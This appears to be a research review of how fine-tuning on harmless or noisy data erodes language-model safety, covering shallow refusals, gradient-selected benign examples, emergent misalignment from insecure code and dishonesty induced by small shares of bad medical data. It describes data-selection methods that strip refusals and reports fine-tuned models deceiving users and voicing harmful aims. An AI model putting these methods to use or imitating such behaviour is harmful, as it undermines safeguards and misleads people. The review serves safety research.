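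Far fewer examples can be enough to weaken refusals. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 Alpaca examples, and the share of unsafe answers on HEx-PHI rose from 6.2 to 75.4 percent. For Qwen2.5 7B it rose from 7.3 to 63.6 percent. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes, but found that 100 random Alpaca examples raised the share of unsafe answers from Llama-2 7B from 0 to only 13 percent. The two studies used different requests and judges, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

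Guo and colleagues' settings also damaged the models' general abilities. Llama 3.1's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6 to 55.0 percent after the 100 examples and to 28.0 percent after 5,000, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Anyone who checked the model's abilities would probably have discarded it. Qwen2.5 is more worrying because it lost less than 5 points on MMLU while its unsafe answers rose by 56 points.

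LoRA made a large difference in the same experiments. After 100 examples, Llama 3.1 gave unsafe answers to 2.4 percent of requests, fewer than before fine-tuning. After 5,000 examples, the rate was 44.8 percent for Llama 3.1 and 9.1 percent for Qwen2.5.

The effect also depends on the task, in ways that are hard to predict. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, trained Llama-2 7B to summarise chat conversations from the SAMSum dataset. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 23.4 percent, while that of Google's Gemma 7B stayed near 2 percent. Training on the GSM8K maths problems raised Llama-2's rate to only 3.3 percent. However, experiments by He and colleagues found a rate of 41 percent after training on 100 GSM8K examples, with large differences between runs. They also found a rate of 34 percent even for Gemma 7B after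 training on 100 random Alpaca examples, and that Llama-2 13B ended up less safe than the 7B version.

Researchers testing the effect of noise therefore can't take their baseline from another paper. A 20-point rise after training on noisy data could be a large effect of noise in one model but smaller than the rise clean data would cause in another.

### Refusals depend on the first few words

Qi and colleagues gave the best-supported explanation in their 2024 paper, where they argued that safety training mostly changes the opening tokens of an answer and leaves later predictions much as they were. Llama-2 7B Chat, for example, started 96 percent of its answers to HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

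A safe opening is nearly enough to prevent harmful answers. When the base versions of Llama-2 and Gemma, which had no safety training, were forced to start each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent for Llama-2 and from 85.4 to 1.0 percent for Gemma. A language model that has begun a refusal usually completes it, so safety training can succeed just by making that opening likely.

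To check whether safety training had taken this shortcut, they compared the chat model with the base model at each position $k$ of a harmful answer, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{p_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

The sum runs over every possible next token $v$, given the request $x$ and the harmful answer up to that point, $y_{<k}$. The divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. As a result, when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model continued harmfully 42 percent of the time.

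Fine-tuning can remove such a thin layer of protection quickly. When the team trained Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples, the predictions for the opening tokens changed most, and harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 87.9 percent within six updates. For harmless data, they tested the explanation by limiting how far the opening tokens could move. Their training objective multiplies the ordinary update for each target token $y_t$ by a weight:

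$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{p_{\text{original}}(y_t)}{p_{\text{new}}(y_t)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the new model's probability for the target token rises above the original model's. The constant $\beta_t$ sets how fast it shrinks, and was 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. When the new model gives a target token three times its original probability, the weight is about 0.2 for the third token of an answer but still 0.95 for the thirtieth.

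With this restriction, training on SAMSum raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers to 3.2 percent, compared with 23.4 percent for ordinary training, and its summaries were almost as good. This is stronger evidence than the divergence measurements because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the damage largely disappeared.

A different training method can reduce this shallowness. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference training with a staged version. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed the 20th to 100th tokens of an unsafe answer 2.7 times as strongly as the standard one. How easily harmless data weakens a model's refusals may therefore depend on how its developer trained it to refuse.

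### Forgetting

Neural networks often lose an earlier skill when they train on something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Qi and colleagues suggested in 2023 that this may be why refusals weaken. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that refusals weakened in Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B models trained on maths, sentiment classification and code. It also treats the loss as forgetting, and adapts remedies from continual learning research.

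In one comparison by Guo and colleagues, refusals faded much faster than other recently learned material, which suggests that forgetting is not the whole explanation. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on a set of news articles, which raised its score on questions about them from 32.1 to 39.4. Training on 100 Alpaca examples then lowered the score to 37.9, so the model kept about four-fifths of its gain. They trained another copy on about 10,000 refusals until it gave no unsafe answers to HEx-PHI. After the same 100 Alpaca examples, 67.5 percent of its answers were unsafe. Their other comparisons are less informative because the first round of training had taught those models little that was new.

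Ten safety examples also completely reversed the damage from 100 Alpaca examples, which suggests that fine-tuning had suppressed the refusals without erasing them. Guo and colleagues argue for the same view because starting each answer with "I'm sorry", a phrase that contains no knowledge about safety, cut one damaged model's unsafe answers from 59.6 to 2.1 percent. This argument is weak, because a refusal opening works almost as well on base models that never had safety training.

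Llama 3.1's MMLU score collapsed after training on 5,000 examples, which suggests that more training may cause more genuine forgetting. With LoRA, however, the same amount of data lowered the score by only about 3 points, and nearly 45 percent of the model's answers still became unsafe. Refusals can evidently disappear even when general knowledge remains largely intact.

The movement of the weights during training also counts against the simple explanation that harmless data merely undoes safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked Qwen3-8B as it trained on 5,000 Dolly examples. It compared the path of the weights with two reference directions, the change produced by extra safety training and the change produced by training on harmful answers. Undoing safety training should have moved the weights backwards along the safety direction,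 but they hardly moved along it and drifted steadily along the harmful one.

The model drifted rapidly at first, but its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Later the drift slowed, yet the score dropped below 1. Safety may therefore decline only slightly until the model has changed by a certain amount, then fall sharply. This would help explain why modest differences in learning rate or dataset can produce such different results.

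### Lists, sums and very short answers

A dataset can also do its damage through a minority of its examples. He and colleagues looked for such examples using gradients. The gradient $\nabla \ell(z)$ of an example $z$ shows how its loss responds to a small change in each weight. If a model with weights $\theta$ takes one training step on $z$ at learning rate $\eta$, reaching weights $\theta'$, the loss on some other example $z'$ falls by approximately

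$$\ell(z';\theta) - \ell(z';\theta') \approx \eta \, \nabla \ell(z) \cdot \nabla \ell(z')$$

When the product is positive, training on $z$ also makes the answer in $z'$ more likely. Training on a recipe could therefore make a weapon instruction more likely, even if the two aren't obviously similar. He et al. ranked each harmless example by how closely its gradient matched those of ten harmful answers, minus how closely it matched those of safe responses to the same requests. A second method compared the model's internal representations of the examples. They then trained Llama-2 7B on 100 examples at a time and had GPT-3.5 rate its answers to 520 harmful requests. Attack success here is the share of answers that received the worst rating.

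| 100 training examples | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Random Alpaca examples | 13.0% |
| Alpaca examples that ask for lists | 39.4% |
| The random examples, with answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% |
| Alpaca maths questions | 56.3% |
| Alpaca examples chosen by gradient | 66.5% |
| Alpaca examples chosen by representation | 71.0% |
| Explicitly harmful examples | 65.8% |

The most damaging harmless examples damaged safety as much as explicitly harmful ones. Many were lists or maths questions. In the rewriting test, attack success quadrupled when the format changed but the subject matter stayed the same, so format alone can matter. This fits the first-token explanation, since an answer that starts with "1." trains the model to open with something other than "I cannot".

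Similarity to harmful answers was a poor guide by itself. When similarity to safe responses was not subtracted, the 100 Alpaca examples with gradients closest to those of harmful answers gave 46.6 percent attack success and the 100 most distant gave 53.1 percent, both far above the rate for randomly chosen examples.

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, needed no harmful examples for their search. They set $z' = z$ in the product above, which gives the squared length of an example's gradient. This number is high for examples to which the model assigns low probability, and researchers already use it to find wrong labels. More than 90 percent of the top-scoring harmless examples had very short answers. Fine-tuning Llama-2 7B on random examples with answers of fewer than four tokens also sharply reduced refusals,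 though the resulting model was of limited use. When asked to recommend an addictive medicine, a model trained on one-token answers replied with only the name of an illegal drug.

Guan and colleagues then adjusted the score to favour longer answers. Training on the 100 highest-scoring examples raised the average harmfulness rating from 1.18 to 3.47 with Alpaca and 3.71 with Dolly, on a scale from 1 to 5. Training on random examples left the rating essentially unchanged. The model also became significantly more harmful when the selected examples made up just 1 percent of a 2,000-example Dolly set.

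Newer models don't seem to need unusual examples to become less safe. Guo and colleagues reversed He and colleagues' approach to train Llama 3.1 8B on the 100 Alpaca examples that should have threatened safety least. It still answered 52.7 percent of requests unsafely, compared with 76.2 percent after training on random examples. With Guan and colleagues' selection method, the figure was 66.7 percent. The choice of examples affected how much safety weakened, but at these settings almost any 100 examples would have weakened it. Llama-2 may be more resistant, so that only examples that push it strongly toward harmful behaviour make it unsafe.

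Which examples are riskiest is also less settled than the work on Llama-2 suggests. Zhang and colleagues found that the riskiest examples for newer models tended to be open-ended questions with longer answers. Using a filter that ranks examples by how much they encourage compliance, they even found 1,000 Alpaca examples that left Llama 3 safer than it was before fine-tuning.

### Similarity to the original safety data

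Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, studied the safety data used to train models to refuse. They suspected that refusals are more fragile when this data resembles the later fine-tuning data. Meta doesn't publish its safety data, so they built their own chat models from the Llama-2 base models. They trained some on the 5,000 safety examples most similar to the planned fine-tuning data, some on the 5,000 least similar, and some on a random 5,000. The table shows the share of unsafe answers to HEx-PHI after fine-tuning.

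| Model and fine-tuning data | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Llama-2 7B, SAMSum | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| Llama-2 13B, Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama-2 13B, SAMSum | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |

The least similar safety data gave the best result in all four cases. The largest difference, in the last row, is the 10.33 points the paper highlights, while the others are only 3 to 5 points. Part of that largest difference seems to have existed before fine-tuning, when the 13B models gave unsafe answers to 16.7 percent of requests if their safety data was similar and 10.3 percent if it was dissimilar, averaged over the study's four fine-tuning datasets. Contrary to the theory, with only 1,000 safety examples, models with random safety data did worse on Alpaca than those with the most similar data.

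The amount of safety data mattered more than similarity, which probably has a real but smaller effect. After training on SAMSum, the 7B model gave unsafe answers to 29.7 percent of requests if it had learned from all 7,700 safety examples, and to about 50 percent if it had learned from 1,000.

### A stronger habit of answering

Alpaca and Dolly consist almost entirely of requests followed by helpful answers, so a model trained on them gets thousands of examples of compliance and hardly any of refusal. Qi and colleagues proposed in 2023 that this emphasis on helpfulness might make models less harmless. Measurements by Zhang and colleagues support the idea. After harmless fine-tuning, Llama 3 could still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones but had become more inclined to comply with both.

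The content of the examples may matter less than the change in behaviour they require. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that training a model to answer where it would previously have declined can weaken its refusals, even when all the data is harmless.

### What noise would add

None of these experiments compared noisy data with a clean version of the same data, so they support predictions about noise but don't test them.

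Fragments and very short replies look the most dangerous. They put all their training signal into the opening tokens, where refusals are weakest, and they tend to have large gradients. The brain rot experiments are consistent with this, since short posts accounted for most of the loss of safety. However, those experiments used raw posts, which have no separate prompts and answers.

Wrong answers should mainly make the weights drift further, since improbable answers produce larger updates, and these continue if the errors have no pattern the model can learn. However, random errors may push the weights in conflicting directions and partly cancel out. They also add no particular pressure on the first words of a response if wrong answers start the same way as right ones. In a classification task where the whole answer is "positive" or "negative", the correct labels already train the model to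 start with something other than a refusal.

Typing mistakes in prompts should hardly affect any of these causes, because the model isn't learning to produce them. Errors of fact or spelling should also do little to change how similar the data is to the original safety examples, because that similarity depends more on subject and format. Toxic text could be an exception because it may resemble the harmful requests in safety data, but the small differences that Hsiung and colleagues found suggest a limited effect.

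How much fine-tuning on unfiltered data strengthens the habit of answering depends on what the data contains. Chat logs may include refusals, which could help the model keep refusing. He and colleagues removed refusals from Alpaca and Dolly before their experiments, so their results don't reflect any such protection. Logs and forum threads can also contain direct answers to questions the model would have declined, and these would weaken refusals further, even when accurate and polite.

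## Experiments with a known share of wrong answers or labels

Several groups have tested the effect of wrong answers directly by fine-tuning models on datasets with a known share of them. Most of this work builds on *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley et al., 2026), which first reported emergent misalignment. The paper came out as a preprint in February 2025 and later appeared in *Nature*.

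### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and several other models on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. The team removed comments and searched for security-related words, so the flaws were almost the only sign that the answers were bad. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that, in conversations unrelated to code, the trained models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

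The main test consists of eight open-ended questions. For example, the user asks how to make a quick buck, says only that they feel bored, offers to grant the model one wish, or asks it to pick historical figures for a dinner party. The team sampled many answers to each question and had GPT-4o judge them.

GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on these eight questions, but only 6 percent of the time on 48 others fixed in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley and colleagues chose the eight afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, which probably inflated the first figure. Rates also differ greatly between models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini gave fewer misaligned answers than GPT-4o, and a *Nature* referee noted that every model except GPT-4o scored about 3 percent or less on the 48 questions. In reply, Betley and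 colleagues cited later work in which GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 48 percent of the time after training on insecure code. The same work found that insecure code had no effect on Qwen3-32B, but that 18 percent of the model's answers were misaligned after training on bad medical advice.

In the original tests, neither secure code nor insecure code requested for educational purposes produced the effect. However, Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational control set gave misaligned answers when the test prompts included cues from its training, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes.

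Betley and colleagues also addressed a referee's objection that narrow training might simply have removed the model's refusals. They compared the insecure-code model with one they had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The two behaved quite differently. The insecure-code model volunteered harmful content even when the user had asked for nothing harmful, so a refusal test can miss emergent misalignment.

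Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, training each on both secure and insecure code. They asked the models to finish 240 neutral sentences and had an LLM judge rate the completions from 0 to 10. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models did so with both random seeds. DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 3.1 and 4.4 points worse after insecure code than after secure code, and Qwen3-235B scored 1.0 and 1.2 points worse. Since both are very large, Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that consistent misalignment requires more than 200 billion parameters. Bad advice written in ordinary prose misaligns much smaller models, so this threshold may hold for insecure code but not for all training data.

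### How much wrong data it takes

A referee also complained that real datasets would usually contain only a small fraction of unsafe examples, a mixture Betley and colleagues hadn't tested. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) tested such mixtures in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, using GPT-4o and data on coding, finance, health and law. Each training run used 6,000 examples, of which 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent were correct. The rest were either obviously or subtly wrong, except in coding, where all were obviously wrong. The researchers ran each of the 35 combinations with three seeds. They tested skill with 100 questions per domain and moral alignment with the existing tests for emergent misalignment.

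Ouyang and colleagues contradict themselves about their results. In the conclusion, they write that 10 percent wrong data causes a dramatic drop in both skill and safety. In the abstract, they write that 10 to 25 percent dramatically harms skill but not moral alignment, and in the results section that the same shares have insignificant effects on both. According to their graph captions, wrong code never affected moral alignment, and wrong advice in the other three domains had a noticeable effect only when it made up more than 75 percent of the data. Skill in those three domains also suffered most at the highest shares of wrong data. It rose sharply as the share of correct data increased from 10 to 25 percent, then levelled off.

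The results section and graphs are more reliable than the conclusion because they report the measurements directly. The conclusion may rest on a comparison with the wrong baseline. The point labelled "100% correct" in the graphs is GPT-4o without any fine-tuning, and the team never trained a model on correct data alone, so the study has no matched control. The untuned model also gave at most one dangerous answer per 100 questions in any domain, so even a handful would look like a large relative increase.

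Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI ran a better-controlled version in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They also used GPT-4o and 6,000 examples per run, but they trained some models only on correct answers to the same kinds of prompts, and these models stayed aligned. They tested the models on 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical. Misalignment appeared once 25 percent of the health advice was subtly wrong. In the code experiments, it appeared only when 75 percent of the answers were insecure, and it was mild. Changes inside the model began at lower shares, before the test detected any bad behaviour.

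The two studies disagree about health advice even though they used the same model and dataset size. Ouyang and colleagues tested at temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so they could easily have missed a tendency that appears in one in twenty answers. The studies may also have scored the answers differently.

Insecure code had even less visible effect when Dubiński and colleagues mixed it with ordinary helpful chat instead of secure code. Even when 90 percent of the examples were insecure code, misaligned answers to the eight standard questions stayed below 0.4 percent for GPT-4o and below 2.1 percent for GPT-4.1. The chat examples resemble the test questions much more than the code does, which probably helped the models keep answering normally. However, prompts that resembled the code still brought out misaligned answers.

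### Dishonesty at 1 percent

*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports harm from much smaller amounts of wrong data. The researchers mixed bad medical answers into a cleaned version of Alpaca and trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the mixture. They counted the bad answers as a percentage of the clean ones, so 1 percent means about 100 bad answers added to 10,000 clean ones.

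They used two tests of honesty. In MASK, a model first answers a plain factual question, which establishes what it believes, and then answers again in a situation that rewards lying. In one example, the model knows that a product contains harmful substances but tells customers that the product is healthy. DeceptionBench also covers the model's written reasoning, and an answer counts as deceptive when the reasoning matches the model's belief but the final answer contradicts that belief.

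With 1 percent bad data, Qwen's honesty score on MASK was 25 percent below the original model's and more than 30 percent below that of a control trained on Alpaca alone. Llama's score was 8 percent below the original's. With 2 percent bad data, Llama's score was apparently 10 percent below the original's but about 40 percent below the control's, which would mean that training on Alpaca alone had raised it by about half. Because the score moves so much after clean training, it isn't a very stable measure of the harm from a few bad examples.

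The DeceptionBench results are less clear. The table gives the share of deceptive answers.

| Bad data relative to clean data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.9% | 21.7% |
| 0% (control) | 25.7% | 18.9% |
| 2% | not listed | 22.8% |
| 5% | 21.1% | 25.0% |
| 10% | 26.0% | 26.1% |
| 20% | 23.5% | 26.3% |
| 30% | 30.6% | not listed |
| 50% | 26.7% | not listed |

Qwen's deception rate rises steadily with the share of bad data, but Llama's doesn't. Llama was less deceptive than its control at 5 percent bad data, and less deceptive at 50 percent than at 30. Hu and colleagues conclude that Llama needs about 30 percent bad data to become more deceptive and Qwen only 2 percent. But the reported percentages are consistent with a test of about 180 questions, so Qwen's rise at 2 percent amounts to roughly seven more deceptive answers, which could easily be chance. The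 steady increase at higher shares is better evidence that bad data made Qwen more deceptive.

General ability didn't fall in either model. Qwen scored 81.5 on GSM8K both in the control and with 5 percent bad data, so a developer who tested only for ability wouldn't have noticed the change in honesty.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) applies the same design to four larger models. With 1 percent bad medical data, dishonesty on MASK rose by about 30 percentage points in Qwen3-235B and 24 in Seed-OSS-36B compared with the untuned models. Cutting the bad data from 50 to 1 percent reduced the harm only modestly, which the report takes as evidence that a tiny amount of bad data is enough. The reduction would also be small if most of the change came from training on Alpaca. The design includes a run with no bad data that could help distinguish these explanations, but the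 text gives no result for it.

### Why the thresholds differ

| Experiment | Model | What the researchers measured | Smallest share of bad data with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, advice | GPT-4o | Moral alignment | Above 75% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, code | GPT-4o | Moral alignment | None up to 90% |
| Wang and colleagues, health advice | GPT-4o | Malicious or unethical answers | 25% |
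| Wang and colleagues, code | GPT-4o | Malicious or unethical answers | 75% |
| Dubiński and colleagues, code with chat | GPT-4o | Misaligned answers to the eight questions | None up to 90% |
| Hu and colleagues, medical answers | Qwen2.5 7B | Honesty under pressure | 1% |
| Hu and colleagues, medical answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Deceptive answers | 30%, but not at 50% |

Much of the gap probably comes from the outcome measured. If bad data multiplied the odds of bad behaviour by 1.6, a model that lied under pressure half the time would then lie about 62 percent of the time. A model that recommended crimes in 0.1 percent of its answers would do so in 0.16 percent, and a test with a few hundred answers would probably record zero both times. Honesty tests are like the first example. Llama scored only 55.1 on one part of MASK even after training on correct medical answers, so a small change in the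 odds could change many answers.

The kind of error matters too. Wang and colleagues found that wrong advice in all eight of the domains they tried, from law to car maintenance, caused more misalignment than insecure code, perhaps because of how they generated the data. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Scoring may explain part of that difference, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd or satirical answers, which the judge counted as incoherent. In Hu and colleagues' tests of Llama on unmixed data, severe medical errors caused more deception than subtle ones (34.5 against 29.4 percent), but for code the order was reversed (26.8 against 31.6 percent). Subtle errors are certainly harder to find, but this evidence doesn't establish that they are generally worse.

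Models differ greatly even when fine-tuned on identical data, as Qwen and Llama do, so no single percentage can serve as a safe limit for wrong data. A developer would have to measure the threshold for the particular model, data and behaviour.

### Number of bad examples or share of the dataset

A percentage also doesn't show how many bad examples there were. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. About 45 percent of the model's answers to 44 test questions were then misaligned. Training on a random 5 percent of that set, or 295 examples, produced a slightly higher rate. Training on 1 percent, or 59 examples, caused little misalignment.

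A few hundred bad examples can misalign a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on nothing else. But Ouyang and colleagues' GPT-4o models showed little moral misalignment after fine-tuning on as many as 4,500 wrong answers mixed with 1,500 right ones. The models and tests differ, but the contrast suggests that good examples counteract bad ones and that the harm doesn't depend only on the number of bad examples.

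In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on a mix of bad medical advice and harmless chat, after either deleting a quarter of the bad examples or replacing them with correct answers to the same questions. Deletion had little measurable effect, while replacement cut the misalignment rate by about a third. Rewording the bad answers without correcting them showed no clear benefit.

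Datasets with the same share of errors can also do quite different amounts of harm, depending on which examples they contain. Paulo and colleagues estimated how much each piece of bad advice contributed to misalignment, then trained new models on selected subsets. One selection of 5 percent of the data led to misalignment rates of up to 60 percent, and another to only 20 percent.

All these experiments use deliberate errors generated by a language model, usually in one domain and one consistent style, whereas the mistakes in ordinary human text are less uniform. In work they describe as preliminary, Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmless human-written datasets, and after five to ten training steps it became mildly misaligned but also slightly incoherent. This suggests that accidental errors may not produce the same coherent misalignment as thousands of deliberately bad answers,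 but it doesn't separate the effect of errors from that of human writing in general.

### Disagreement in preference data

A wrong label in preference data marks the worse of two answers as the better one. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects published estimates of how often this happens. For MT-Bench, a set of conversations, 19 to 37 percent of crowd workers' choices were wrong when measured against a standard such as expert judgement. Labels from AI systems were wrong about 15 to 42 percent of the time, depending on the dataset.

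People can disagree without either of them being wrong. In a check of 300 prompts described in *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed with each other on nearly 80 percent of pairs, while language models agreed with each other on more than 90 percent. Models may agree more because they share biases, so their higher agreement doesn't show that their labels are better.

The same person's ratings can also vary between similar prompts. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined pairs of similar prompts rated by the same annotator. In the PRISM dataset, the typical annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart for more than half of these pairs. Some of the differences may be reasonable, because similar prompts can call for different answers. But if a person's preferences change this much between similar prompts, checking the labels will not produce a single correct one.

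### What flipped labels do to helpfulness and safety

Reward models usually learn from preferences through the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score $r$ and sets the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If a random share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is flipped, the probability in the training data becomes $\tilde p$, where

$$\tilde p - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

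Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 90 percent of the time. If 30 percent of the labels are flipped, A wins only 66 percent of the comparisons in the data. The reward model can still learn that A is better, but it will give A a smaller advantage. If half the labels are flipped, the data no longer shows a preference.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that the accuracy of reward models hardly changed until 30 to 40 percent of labels were flipped, although their predictions moved closer to 50 percent. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that flipping 10 percent of labels in HH-RLHF lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. But the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved when about 16 percent of labels were flipped for a DeBERTa model and 33 percent for Gemma-2-2B. A developer who checks only accuracy would therefore notice little change even as the training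 signal weakened considerably.

Gao and colleagues tested how wrong preference labels affect the model that writes the answers. They trained T5-Large, a small model with 770 million parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful conversations. A larger reward model supplied the "true" preferences, and they made between 5 and 50 percent of these wrong before applying DPO. They measured how often the trained model's answers beat those of the version without preference training.

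Below 30 percent noise, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 percent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Preference training still helped slightly at 45 percent noise and did harm at 50 percent. Whether the errors were random or concentrated on close calls made little difference. These results may not predict how people would rate a modern assistant, because the model was very small and the same reward model defined the correct labels and scored the final answers. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also finds that standard DPO is among the methods most sensitive to flipped labels, while losses designed to tolerate errors are less affected.

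There is less evidence about safety. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some of a reward model's training labels with random ones and tested the model on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. With half the labels random, average accuracy fell from 84.3 to 75.7 percent. A random label is often right by chance, so this is milder than flipping half the labels. In the safety category, accuracy was 89.7 percent without noise and stayed between 74.3 and 89.5 percent under every kind of noise except entirely random labels. Safe and unsafe answers may be easier to tell apart than good and slightly better ones.

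This doesn't show that an assistant trained with such a reward model would remain safe. Pan and colleagues warn that a language model can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes, scoring higher without giving better answers. No published experiment appears to have flipped a known share of safety preferences and then measured how often the resulting chat model refuses harmful requests.

Errors that all favour the same behaviour may be worse than random ones because they don't cancel out. Hu and colleagues studied such errors by having Llama 3.1 8B act as a therapist to simulated users, some of whom were biased and rewarded bad advice, such as encouragement to start drinking again. They then trained Llama on the conversations that users had rated highest. With no biased users, 27.9 percent of its answers on DeceptionBench were deceptive. The rate was 30.5 percent with one biased user in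 ten, which is only about four more answers, but it reached 33.5 percent when half the users were biased and 36.5 percent when all of them were. KTO, a training method that also learns from the lowest-rated conversations, led to a smaller rise, to 32.2 percent when all the users were biased.

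## Experiments with crude, odd and toxic language

Forum and chat data contains plenty of text that is accurate and harmless but breaks the norms of a polite assistant, such as a correct answer full of swearing. The effects of training on such text are less obvious than those of training on wrong answers. The evidence comes mostly from small experiments that individual researchers posted on the discussion site LessWrong in 2025, some of which are more reliable than others.

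### Correct answers about excrement

In *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, Bostock (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, on 200 short questions and answers. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote them, with instructions to make the answers scatological but correct, and not harmful or misleading. For example, the assistant tells a new cat owner to buy a litter box, and when a user asks what they might find on a pavement, it answers "Dog poo". A separate Claude instance checked the answers and found none harmful.

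Bostock then asked the original and fine-tuned models the eight standard questions for emergent misalignment, 200 times each. GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers for harmfulness and coherence, and Bostock kept those with a coherence score above 50. Harmful answers were rare, but the fine-tuned model gave them much more often than the original. They included a wish to hack into government systems and encouragement to mix household cleaning products, which can release chlorine gas. These answers had nothing to do with excrement, so the fine-tuning had changed more than the topics the model wrote about.

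At first the experiment had no matched control. Owain Evans, who co-wrote the original study of emergent misalignment, commented that fine-tuning on harmless data can make 1 to 2 percent of a model's answers to these questions misaligned. Bostock then trained a control with the same settings and questions, but with ordinary answers from Claude. The control gave fewer harmful answers, so something about the scatological answers did make the model more harmful.

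The size of the effect is much less certain. Bostock did the original work in an afternoon and published plots of the scores, but no rate of misaligned answers. The judge mostly gave scores in steps of five, and most answers got exactly 5 out of 100. Some answers it rated as harmful were fairly mild, such as asking to hear the user's deepest secret. The experiment apparently had one training run per dataset and no human scoring, so it provides reasonable evidence for little more than that harmless crude data can cause occasional harmful answers in this model.

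### The starting-loss objection

Bostock also noticed a problem with the control. Training on the scatological answers began with a loss of about 6 nats, compared with about 3 for the ordinary answers, and both runs ended near 1. A nat is the unit of loss when the formula uses natural logarithms. An average loss of $L$ nats per token corresponds to a typical token probability of

$$p = e^{-L}$$

The original model therefore gave each token of an ordinary answer a probability of about 5 percent, and each token of a scatological answer about 0.25 percent. To reach a loss of 1 nat, the run on ordinary answers had to lower it by 2 nats and the run on scatological answers by 5, so the scatological data changed the model's predictions about two and a half times as much. Since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety, this larger change might explain the extra harm even if crudeness had no effect.

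The length of the answers may add to the problem. Many of the scatological answers are only a few words long, and Guan and colleagues found that very short answers on any subject can break a model's refusals. Bostock didn't report whether Claude's ordinary answers were equally short.

Another LessWrong user tested the objection by rewriting the scatological answers in the style of non-dual meditation traditions, which teach that the self and the world are not separate. The rewritten text describes a farmer spreading manure as consciousness fertilising itself. The user kept the rest of the procedure the same.

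| Training answers | Starting loss | Typical token probability | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 nats | 5% | Fewer than with scatological answers |
| Scatological | 6 nats | 0.25% | Most |
| Scatological and non-dual | 7 nats | 0.1% | Fewer than with scatological answers |

The non-dual answers had the highest starting loss, but the model trained on them was less harmful than Bostock's and didn't suggest hacking or mixing cleaning products. The user also tried improving the style of the scatological answers without using non-dual language, and that model still gave harmful answers. The harm therefore seems to depend on the kind of speaker the data suggests, as well as on how unfamiliar the data is.

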